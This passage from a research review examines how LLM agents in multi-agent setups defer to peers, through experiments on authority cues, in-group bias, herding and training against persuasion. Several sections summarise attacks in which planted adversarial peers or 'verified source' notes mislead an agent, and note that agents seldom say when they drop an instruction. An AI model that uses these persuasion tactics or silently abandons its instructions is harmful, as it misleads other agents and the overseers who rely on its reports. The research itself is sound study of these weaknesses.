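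Some models do better when the prompt states which instruction takes priority. When each instruction had a number and the prompt gave priority to the lowest, Qwen3.5-27B followed that rule about 94% of the time, while the smallest models did little better than chance. But by Laddha and colleagues' keyword count, at most 3% of replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged, so an agent that drops its instruction will usually not say so.

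### Evidence from inside one model

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for these conflicts inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 120,000 prompts modeled on those of Geng and colleagues. Zeng first trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state. From the state just before the reply began, the probes predicted whether the reply would follow the first instruction, the second or neither, scoring above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the signal was present by about the tenth of the model's 32 layers.

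The probes for authority, expertise and consensus relied on similar patterns of internal activity, while the probes for conflicts between system prompt and user relied on a different one. Zeng interprets this as the model representing the two kinds of conflict differently. But the prompts also differed in layout, with both instructions in the user's message whenever a social cue was present, so the probes may partly have detected where the instructions were.

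Zeng next estimated how much each instruction pushed the model towards or away from the first word of its reply:

| Conflict | Instructions pushed in opposite directions | Higher-ranking instruction won, in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Majority against minority | 16.4% | 71.7% |

On this evidence, the model registers conflicts between the system prompt and the user at least as often as conflicts between a majority and a minority, but it seldom follows the system prompt over the user. The difference in the first column is uncertain, because the workshop's version of the abstract for *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% for conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

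The intervention was less informative. Zeng took the model's average internal state on majority–minority prompts, subtracted its average on system–user prompts, and added the difference to the model's state while it answered "What is the capital of China?" The system prompt and the user gave different length instructions, one asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than thirty. Adding a larger multiple of the difference produced shorter answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that this strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gave the instruction. But it might just shorten replies, and adding a random vector of the same size also shortened them in one of the two arrangements.

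Another reason for caution about probe results is that a model can hold information without using it much. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that the internal state of Qwen3.5-9B clearly distinguished a peer described as a professor from one described as a member of the public, but the description hardly affected the answer.

### A peer's answer is not an order

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should obey, but a peer that says "The answer is A" has not given an instruction. An agent could rank the system prompt above everything else, try to answer accurately as it asks, and still choose A because it treats four peers' agreement as good evidence. Better training in the hierarchy would not change this unless the system prompt also specified how much weight to give the peers.

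Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models cover which agents a model should obey, and treat the output of tools and subordinate agents as information. They don't specify how much that information should count when another agent disagrees. A failure to rank instructions could explain why an agent ignores "do not change your answer because others disagree", but it doesn't explain why the agent found its peers persuasive.

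### Whether deference is a trained default

Agents often conform without any instruction to do so. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, agents with an assigned private opinion took part in a group conversation. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered conformity by only 3 points on average. When the experimenters also removed the goal of fitting in, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% across eight models. A designer who writes "think independently" may therefore work against a strong tendency, but this result doesn't show where the tendency comes from.

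One possible cause is training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites earlier work showing that people favored replies that agreed with the user. A model that learned to agree with users might also agree with peers.

If so, it should be most willing to agree with people. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including science questions and a text version of Asch's line test. They scored only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, then showed it seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. A sentence in the system prompt put the model in a group, and a label beside each answer gave the participant's group. With no groups, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3%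 of the time. With groups, the rates were:

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed fellow AIs more than they followed humans. A habit of pleasing people would produce the opposite preference, and it would not explain why the models resisted strangers from Group Green. Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source of this behavior is the models' training text, which is full of people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

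The models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, which would explain why labelling them as human made little difference. All 12 models had also been through instruction training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that training from what the models had already learned from text. Comparing them with versions of the same models from before that training would help.

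The Blue and Green result is also evidence that agents still use the system prompt once peers appear. Soffer and colleagues swapped the two colors, and the results stayed within 1%. If the models had only been biased against the word "Green", their behavior would have reversed. They must have combined the sentence in the system prompt with the labels in the user's message, even though the sentence contained no instruction to treat anyone differently.

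Dissent usually helps people resist a group, but it sometimes made the model conform more. When a majority from the model's own group was wrong, adding one member of the other group who gave the right answer raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. A right answer from a member of the majority's own group had almost no effect.

Credentials also affected conformity. Describing the wrong majority as safety-aligned raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and describing the majority as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. Each description was a single unverified claim with little bearing on whether the participants knew any physics.

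### When following peers is reasonable

An agent that can't tell which answer is right has good reason to consider what others think. Qu and colleagues note that several experiments have found that models revise their answers more readily when they are less confident. Psychologists distinguish this informational influence, where people follow others because the others may know better, from normative influence, where they follow others to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* applies the distinction to LLMs. A lack of evidence about which answer is right can explain only informational influence.

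Some cues do have the influence that an agent weighing evidence would give them. The experimenters in *Who Convinced Whom?* described a peer either as a tenured professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured the odds that the model would prefer the peer's answer to the one it had given earlier. The figures below are the factors by which each change multiplied those odds:

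| Change in the description of the peer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor record to a strong one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Record mattered more than rank in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The content of the message also mattered. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied the odds by about 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the answer without the reasoning.

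Who appeared to have written the message also made a large difference. When the experimenters swapped labels so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own previous answer, without changing the words, the odds of the model preferring the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. This resembles the in-group favoritism that Soffer and colleagues found. A prompt that clearly marks an agent's earlier answer as its own may help the agent keep its view.

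Other cues can lead an agent to a wrong answer even when the text it is given states the right one. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent made a final decision after reading what five peers wrote, and some of those peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Some questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias in which half the passages state the answer and half leave it open.

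On gender questions where the passage stated the answer, GPT-4o was right 93% of the time with five honest peers, 66% with three adversaries among the five, and 39% with five adversaries. The reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% when all five peers were adversaries. A lack of evidence doesn't explain these errors. However, each adversary replaced an honest peer, so the number of peers supporting the right answer fell as the number opposing it rose.

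Ko and colleagues also varied how the adversaries argued:

- **Apparent expertise.** More capable models made more effective adversaries. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen2.5 7B agent scored 30% against three adversaries that used the same model and 23% against three that used Qwen2.5 14B. The agent didn't know which model its peers used, so any expertise had to show in the text. GPT-4o adversaries lowered the score slightly less, to 25%, perhaps because agents find text from their own model family more convincing.
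- **Length.** A single adversary that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about 10 points where the BBQ passage stated the answer. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so length may not be the cause.
- **Style.** Claims of expertise and displays of formal logic made three adversaries more persuasive to Qwen2.5 14B on MMLU-Pro. On BBQ, style lowered accuracy by up to 7 points where the passage left the answer open and had no effect where the passage stated it. Qwen2.5 7B was no easier to mislead with any of the styles.

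No instruction opposed these cues. The system prompts asked the deciding agent to integrate or weigh the other agents' responses, and the question began "Based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed five wrong peers was arguably following its instructions.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a note beginning "According to the verified source" led seven of eight models to abandon 45% to 88% of the trivia answers they had got right. The same caution applies here, since a model has some reason to believe a verified source, and the note's effect alone doesn't show that it would override an instruction to ignore it. The internal evidence is stronger than in Zeng's experiment. The researchers isolated a pattern of activity associated with such notes, and adding it to a model's internal state could reverse correct answers when the prompt contained no note.

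Some apparent deference to peers may be a response to repetition rather than to the peers themselves. When four peers each say "The answer is A", they also repeat A four times, and *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that conformity experiments have not separated the effect of repetition from the effect of other speakers. If repetition causes much of the conformity, an instruction about how to treat peers addresses the wrong cause.

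Having agents write out their reasoning weakened several of these effects. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between groups. This would be consistent with agents leaning on social cues partly because they have not worked out the answer, but reasoning also gives them more chance to override a habit.

### The few direct tests

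Very few experiments test a peer cue against an explicit instruction to resist it, and nearly all of those use agreement among the peers as the cue. Cho and colleagues did this with the instruction "Please be stubborn." Weng and colleagues did it when they tested their remedies, and they found that an instruction can substantially weaken the influence of a unanimous group.

Hussain and Nielbo provide the best evidence because they used the same instructions on easy and hard questions. With the persona prompt, which tells the agent not to defer, the models kept 79% of their correct answers against four wrong peers on MMLU but only 23% on SimpleQA. The peers' agreement outweighed the instruction on SimpleQA, whereas on MMLU the models mostly kept their answers even without the instruction. Neither vague wording nor a failure to prioritize the system prompt can explain this difference, because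 the instruction and its place in the prompt were the same for both sets of questions. The models' knowledge of the questions did differ, so a lack of evidence is the most natural explanation, possibly together with a habit of deferring when unsure.

Whether an instruction can cancel the effect of identity, credentials, length or style remains largely untested. Soffer and colleagues' experiment could test this for group identity by adding one sentence to the system prompt, such as "Disregard which group the other participants belong to." If the gap between 16.4% and 4.2% closed, designers could remove that influence with an instruction. If the gap remained, vague wording would be a poor explanation because the instruction is explicit, and so would neglect of the system prompt, because the models demonstrably use it to work out which group they are in.

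## From one agent's instruction to the behaviour of the group

An instruction may make each agent keep its answer about as often as the designer wants in tests against scripted peers, but a group of these agents may still not behave as intended. Scripted peers never react, whereas in a real group each agent's answer becomes part of what the others read, so a change in one agent can spread through the group or cancel out. Two simple models from the social sciences show how far a group's behaviour can depart from what tests of its members would suggest.

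### More stubborn agents, same average

In a simple version of the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, an agent's next opinion depends only on what the others think now and what the agent itself thought at the start:

next opinion = s × average of the other agents' opinions + (1 − s) × own starting opinion

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent yields to its peers. An instruction such as "be stubborn" should lower s.

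For example, five agents hold opinions on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes). Four start at 1 and one starts at 0. If s is 0.8, the dissenter sees four opinions of 1 and moves to 0.8. Each of the others sees three opinions of 1 and one of 0, an average of 0.75, and moves to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, which is also 0.8. All five agree at this step, but they diverge at the next because each is still drawn towards its starting opinion.

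Let M be the opinion at which the four settle and m the opinion at which the dissenter settles. At that point another round changes nothing, so

m = s × M

M = s × (3M + m) / 4 + (1 − s).

Solving the two equations gives M = 4 / (4 + s) and m = 4s / (4 + s). These formulas give the first two rows of the table. The last two rows come from the same calculation with different values of s for the dissenter and the majority.

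| Who yields how much | Majority settles at | Dissenter settles at | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, s = 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Everyone, s = 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Dissenter 0.4, majority 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Dissenter 0.8, majority 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Halving s for everyone changes the individual agents' opinions. The dissenter ends at 0.36 instead of 0.67, so it leans towards no. But the average stays at 0.80, because the dissenter's opinion falls by the same amount as the other four rise combined. A designer who looks only at the average or the majority vote would conclude that the instruction had no effect. A designer who counts unanimous groups, as Cho and colleagues did, would see a change, but only once s fell below about 0.57, where the dissenter crosses the midpoint.

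Giving the same instruction to the dissenter alone lowers the group's average much more, from 0.80 to 0.55. A test of single agents can't distinguish these cases, because the instruction lowers s by the same amount in each.

### One agent's threshold

LLM agents often have to choose between options or decide whether to speak up, and small changes may then not average out across the group. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described groups in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Such groups can produce a cascade, in which each choice becomes evidence for the next and early choices determine later ones.

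Suppose 20 agents are deciding whether to object to a plan, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. The agent with threshold 0 objects unprompted. That leads the agent with threshold 1 to object, those two objections are enough for the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 20 object.

If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first agent still objects, but no other agent's threshold is met, so the cascade stops at one objection. The average threshold rises only from 9.5 to 9.55, and the other 19 agents are unchanged. If the designer instead raises the highest threshold from 19 to 20, 19 agents still object.

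The effect of an instruction to the whole group can be just as unpredictable. If it raises every threshold by one, none of the 20 agents objects, but if it lowers every threshold by one, nothing changes because all 20 were already objecting.

### Groups that stay on the wrong side

Neither model was built for LLMs, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measures how LLM agents respond to majorities of different sizes and uses the results to predict what groups would do. It covers nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from abortion policy to cats and dogs. At each step, one of 50 agents reads a list of the others' opinions and picks a side. The prompt doesn't include the agent's own previous opinion.

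For nearly all the pairs, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion follows an S-shaped curve:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own bias towards one side. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

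The experimenters found that a group can keep a position its members would not otherwise choose. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When 90% of agents started on the second, almost every group stayed there. When 70% did, some groups settled on the first and others on the second. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups of the same LLM always ended up favoring renewables, whatever the starting split.

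The experimenters call the stuck state collective misalignment, meaning only that the group has settled on a different option from the one it chooses from an even start. The option it settles on need not be wrong or harmful.

According to the theory, a group can stay stuck if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than a critical value:

critical bias = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This formula suggests what a meta-instruction would have to achieve. Suppose agents have a bias of 0.2 towards the right answer, but nearly all of them start on the wrong one. An instruction to rely less on the majority lowers β:

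| β | Critical bias | Where the group settles | Chance that one agent picks the right answer against a 94% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 99% wrong | 2% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 94% wrong | 6% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 97% right | 12% |

Lowering β from 3 to 2 triples the chance that a single agent does not conform, but the group stays almost entirely wrong. A further reduction to 1.5 only doubles that chance, yet the group recovers. Both changes would look like small improvements in a test of single agents, because the agent would still conform nearly every time.

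These values are invented, but the region where groups can get stuck contained more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The experimenters checked the region's boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored side. The boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favored side.

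When the experimenters reworded the introduction to the list of opinions, the curve stayed S-shaped every time, but β and h changed enough that a group might get stuck under one wording and recover under another. None of these wordings was a meta-instruction, so the results don't show how far a meta-instruction could lower β.

A temporary influence can also have lasting effects. The experimenters added 35 scripted agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the opinion that the scripted agents had pushed on the question about gender, but on renewable energy even 225 scripted agents had no lasting effect. If instructed agents behaved like the scripted ones, withdrawing a bad instruction from some agents might not return the group to its earlier state.

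The setup probably exaggerates how easily groups get stuck. Agents saw two short labels and a list of opinions, with no arguments or facts, and the experimenters turned off extended reasoning or minimised it. Agents with evidence about the question might have a larger bias towards the right answer, so a group would be less likely to stay wrong.

### Public agreement among private dissenters

Agents may also publicly agree with a view that most of them are instructed to oppose. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people go along with a view they privately reject because each believes the others support it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, published in August 2026, tested eight LLMs for this in 100 invented scenarios, such as one in which a neighborhood association wants to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers. In each scenario, prompts gave 16 of the 20 agents a private belief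 against the proposal and the other four a private belief in favor.

The agents first stated their views privately and then took part in two rounds of group discussion. Depending on the LLM, between 64% and 94% of the dissenters failed to oppose the proposal in public. The dissenters' prompts included a statement that other people seemed supportive and a goal of fitting in, so the experimenters removed each of these in turn and then both. The figures are the percentage of dissenters who conformed:

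| LLM | Full prompt | Without the goal of fitting in | Without the statement about support | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 52.4 | 62.7 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 65.2 | 84.1 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 83.5 |
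| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 55.4 | 74.9 | 52.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 91.6 |

The same edit to every dissenter's prompt had very different effects on different groups. Removing the goal of fitting in lowered conformity by 37 points in Llama and by nothing to speak of in Kimi. In DeepSeek, conformity rose whichever part the experimenters removed. Removing the goal lowered conformity by 12 points on average. (The paper's text gives 14 points for the goal, and reductions of 15 to 40 points in the five most responsive LLMs, but its own table works out at 9 to 37.)

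The effects also aren't additive. In Llama, removing the statement alone lowered conformity by 17 points and removing the goal alone lowered it by 37, but removing both lowered it by only 40, not the 54 a designer would expect from adding the separate results.

The paper concludes that conformity comes from the interaction and not from instructions. The experiment does not fully support this, because one source of pressure stayed in every version of the prompt. Each scenario described who had endorsed the proposal, and the experimenters designed this description to discourage dissent. In the leaf-blower scenario, agents were told that opposing the rule "could look like being anti-environment". The experiment also has no condition in which agents speak publicly without a stated norm, so some of the apparent conformity may be politeness.

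The experimenters' measure of conformity is another weakness. A program searched each public statement for words such as "oppose" and "concerns", or "support" and "reasonable". If it found none of these words, it scored the statement as neutral, and neutral statements counted as conformity. An agent that asked a question or mentioned a cost without using a listed word could therefore count as having hidden its opposition.

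For GPT-4o mini, human ratings agreed with the program's on 82% of scenarios and showed more conformity, at 70% compared with 58%. So the program doesn't seem to have exaggerated conformity in that LLM, but this is little evidence about the other seven, which may express doubts in different words.

After the two rounds, the experimenters added a message from someone with serious concerns who asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" They counted it as a cascade if public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, at most 26% with any other LLM, and none with Kimi.

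Granovetter's model could explain the low rates if most agents need to see more than one dissenter before joining in. The model fits a second result less well. When the message claimed that several people had privately shared the speaker's concerns, cascades rose to 64% of scenarios in GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% in Llama. When it reported an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the proposal, the rates were only 25% and 36%, even though the poll showed more allies. The agents may have doubted the poll, or found an unnamed group of colleagues more persuasive than a statistic.

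### Early choices that become evidence

In the experiments with scripted peers, the experimenters set the size of the majority. Groups can also form majorities on their own, by accident. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, from October 2026, adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

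The LLM version used 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In one group, agents saw nothing about earlier choices. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In eight more, they saw the same counts, with the titles sorted by them. The experimenters repeated this with 13 LLMs, using 168,480 agents in total.

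The study measured how far a group's recommendations departed from those of agents who chose independently. If p is a song's share of recommendations in the group and q is its share among independent agents, this divergence is the sum over all songs of p × log(p / q). It is zero when the two shares match for every song.

On average, the LLM groups diverged about nine times as far as the human groups with a randomly ordered list and about four times as far with a sorted one. Five of the LLMs were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models with a random list and 3.2 times as far with a sorted one. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far with the sorted list.

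"Nine times" makes the difference seem larger than it is, because divergence grows faster than the change in the shares. If independent agents like two songs equally, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02. A shift to 90% and 10% is four times as large, but its divergence is 0.37, about 18 times as large. The average difference between parallel groups grows in step with the shares. On that measure, reasoning models were only modestly less predictable than people, while the other LLMs were more than twice as unpredictable.

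The first few agents had a lot of influence. The table shows how closely songs' shares among later agents correlated with their shares among the first 30, and how closely the group's shares correlated with those of independent agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Participants | Random list: match with first 30 | Random list: match with independent choices | Sorted list: match with first 30 | Sorted list: match with independent choices |
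|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other LLMs | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

With the random list, people's later choices had little to do with what the first 30 people picked. Among LLM agents, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later ones better in nearly every case. Human groups also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16, popularity moved closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment. Some LLM groups moved closer to independent taste and others moved further from it, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero.

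The comparison with humans is only rough. People heard different songs and decided whether to download them, and the experimenters treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark. The comparison between LLMs is stronger because all 13 had the same songs and task.

This experiment tests feedback rather than instructions, since the prompts didn't tell agents to follow or ignore the counts. But it does give a reason to test meta-instructions on whole groups. If an instruction made the first 30 agents slightly less sensitive to the counts, the counts everyone else saw would change too, so the instruction could affect the group much more than it affects any one agent.

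The three group experiments gave different results on whether better LLMs are less prone to this. In the song experiment, LLMs with higher scores on a general index of ability diverged less (correlation −0.85 with the sorted list). In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, ability and conformity were unrelated. In the experiment with opinion pairs, larger versions of the same LLM tended to follow the majority more strongly. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent given lyrics can judge them for itself, while an agent given only a list of opinions can use its ability for little except reading the list. Upgrading the LLM therefore may not make a group more independent.

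### When discussion makes the vote worse

Influence can lower a group's accuracy even if it makes each agent more accurate. Suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is then right 64.8% of the time, because two correct agents can outvote one that is wrong. Now suppose an instruction to consider one another's answers raises each agent's accuracy to 63% but makes them always agree. The vote is then right only 63% of the time, 1.8 percentage points less than before.

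Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after debate. They formed ten kinds of three-agent group from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered alone, then debated for two rounds. For the debate, the researchers prompted them to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine both their own solution and the others'.

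On CommonsenseQA, the vote after debate was less accurate than the vote before it in all ten kinds of group, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, accuracy fell in seven, with the largest drop, from 40% to 28%, in a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose in six and fell in four. Many of the changes are small compared with their standard errors, but it would be surprising for all ten to fall on CommonsenseQA by chance, even though the groups share LLMs and questions.

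The prompt was about as balanced as a short meta-instruction can be, but it didn't prevent the losses. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. Scores for groups of three GPT-4o mini agents changed by less than a point on all three sets, so the same wording didn't lead to losses in every group. The comparison is between debate and no debate, so it doesn't show whether a different instruction would have avoided the losses.

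### Prompts that changed how a group coordinated

The best evidence that a prompt can steer a group comes from a game in which agents have to behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, with the goal of making the guesses add up to a hidden target. Agents didn't know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

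Ten agents whose guesses must add up to a target will usually fail if they all reason identically. If the target is 123, they close in on 12 and 13, which give sums of 120 and 130, and then swing between the two. To succeed, three agents have to guess 13 while seven guess 12, and no single agent can arrange that split.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and added an instruction to think through what others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". This instruction tells an agent how to take its peers into account, but it is not quite a meta-instruction in the usual sense because the agents never see a peer's answer.

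The third prompt clearly changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents, taken together, predict the size of the group's next error. After correction for chance, the predictive value was indistinguishable from zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, but clearly positive with the added instruction. Agents given this instruction also differed from one another more consistently. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into a coordinated group.

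Other measures in the same paper give mixed results. One tests whether two agents' guesses together predict their next guesses better than either agent's guess does alone. The result was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the added instruction. Under a stricter version of that test, only the groups with the added instruction passed. The instruction changed coordination, but whether it increased coordination depends on how the term is defined.

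It did not clearly help groups to win. Success rates for GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other LLMs, which succeeded at these rates:

| LLM | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and instruction to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
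| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Each figure is based on about 100 groups, and the clearest gains came from personas in Gemini and Qwen3. Adding the instruction to consider others raised success slightly in one LLM and lowered it in three. A persona gives each agent a different starting point, which may be all this game requires. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

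Thinking about other agents also caused Qwen3 agents to often get stuck in their written reasoning as they tried to work out whether the others had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced this by adding an instruction to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. A precise instruction about an agent's own next step can therefore help a group, but this one had little to do with how the agent treated its peers.

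Riedl's instruction to consider others had two advantages over most meta-instructions. Following it served the agents' goal, unlike following a prompt that merely forbids collusion. And after every round, the group learned whether its total was too high or too low, so it could discover an error from feedback that didn't depend on its members' opinions. Neither the agents recommending songs nor the groups stuck on a disfavored opinion had such feedback. When an agent in one of the stuck groups looked for evidence about whether the majority was right, it found mostly the majority's own opinion.

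## Training agents to weigh their peers

Training can give a single agent feedback that doesn't depend on its peers' opinions, as Riedl's groups had after every round. Developers can use a meta-instruction to ask an agent to yield only when its peers are right, but that doesn't show the agent how to tell when they are. With training-time control, developers give a model thousands of questions with peers who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, check its answers against a key, and adjust its weights to make right answers more likely. The model may then learn which signals to trust, even if nobody could describe them in a prompt.

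### One episode, two kinds of training

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. The agent chose B on its own, and its three peers chose C, C and A.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes the desired reply to each question, such as "The best answer is C". The training program then changes the model's weights slightly to make each word of that reply more probable. The model learns what to answer, but a reply this short doesn't show how to choose between B and C.

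In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, usually with some reasoning, and a program scores them. Say it writes eight replies, of which two end in C and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

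Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so it strengthens whatever reasoning led to C, whether the model checked the peers' answer or just counted votes.

The result of training therefore depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose that in each episode, either the agent's first answer or its peers' unanimous answer is right, but not both. If the peers are right half the time, an agent that always yields gets an average reward of 0.5, as does one that never yields. An agent that examines both answers and picks the right one 80% of the time gets 0.8, so training favors it. But if the peers are right in 90% of episodes, an agent that always yields gets 0.9, so the same reward favors yielding without examining the answers.

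### Training in one direction and in both

In an early experiment, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared training models to resist persuasion, to accept it, and to do both. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debated trivia questions. At each turn, the speaker wrote several replies under different prompts, some to persuade with logic, emotion or credibility, and others to be accepting or resistant.

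These replies formed a tree of possible conversations. Each reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus the points of the replies that followed from it. When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the researchers trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. The meta-instructions produced a range of behavior, and the answer key determined which behavior was right in each conversation.

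One version of each model trained only on examples of resisting, one only on examples of accepting, and one on an equal mix. The test used new trivia conversations in which a single partner argued either for a wrong answer against a right one or the reverse. The figures are percentages of right final answers, so the two columns correspond roughly to Resistance and Receptivity with one peer:

| Model | Training | Partner argues for a wrong answer | Partner argues for the right answer |
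|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| | Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

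Training the two smaller models only to resist had the same drawback as the prompts Hussain and Nielbo tested, but it was more severe. Llama 3.1 8B kept twice as many right answers but accepted a third as many corrections. The 70B model got worse at both, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer.

Balanced training raised both measures in the 70B model. In the 8B model, it more than doubled the first and left the second about the same. Mistral accepted 6 points fewer corrections, a drop about as large as the variation between its training runs, but kept 28 points more of its right answers. Training does not seem to have simply traded one measure for the other in any of the three models.

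Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. How confident either side sounded made no clear difference. The model had apparently learned to compare the answers using knowledge it already had, an improvement that instructions to resist peers failed to produce.

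The effect carried over to some new situations. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. On a test with persistent misinformation, training reduced the rate at which the model adopted false claims from 61% to 23%.

The training also helped in pairs. With an untrained 8B partner, average accuracy after discussing trivia questions rose from 71.7% to about 74%, and it depended less on which model spoke first. The same happened on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions not covered in training. Untrained pairs ended at 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did, while pairs with the balanced 70B model reached 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. But the partner was one of the two models whose debates had supplied the training data, and no group had more than two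 members.

### Prompts and training on the same task

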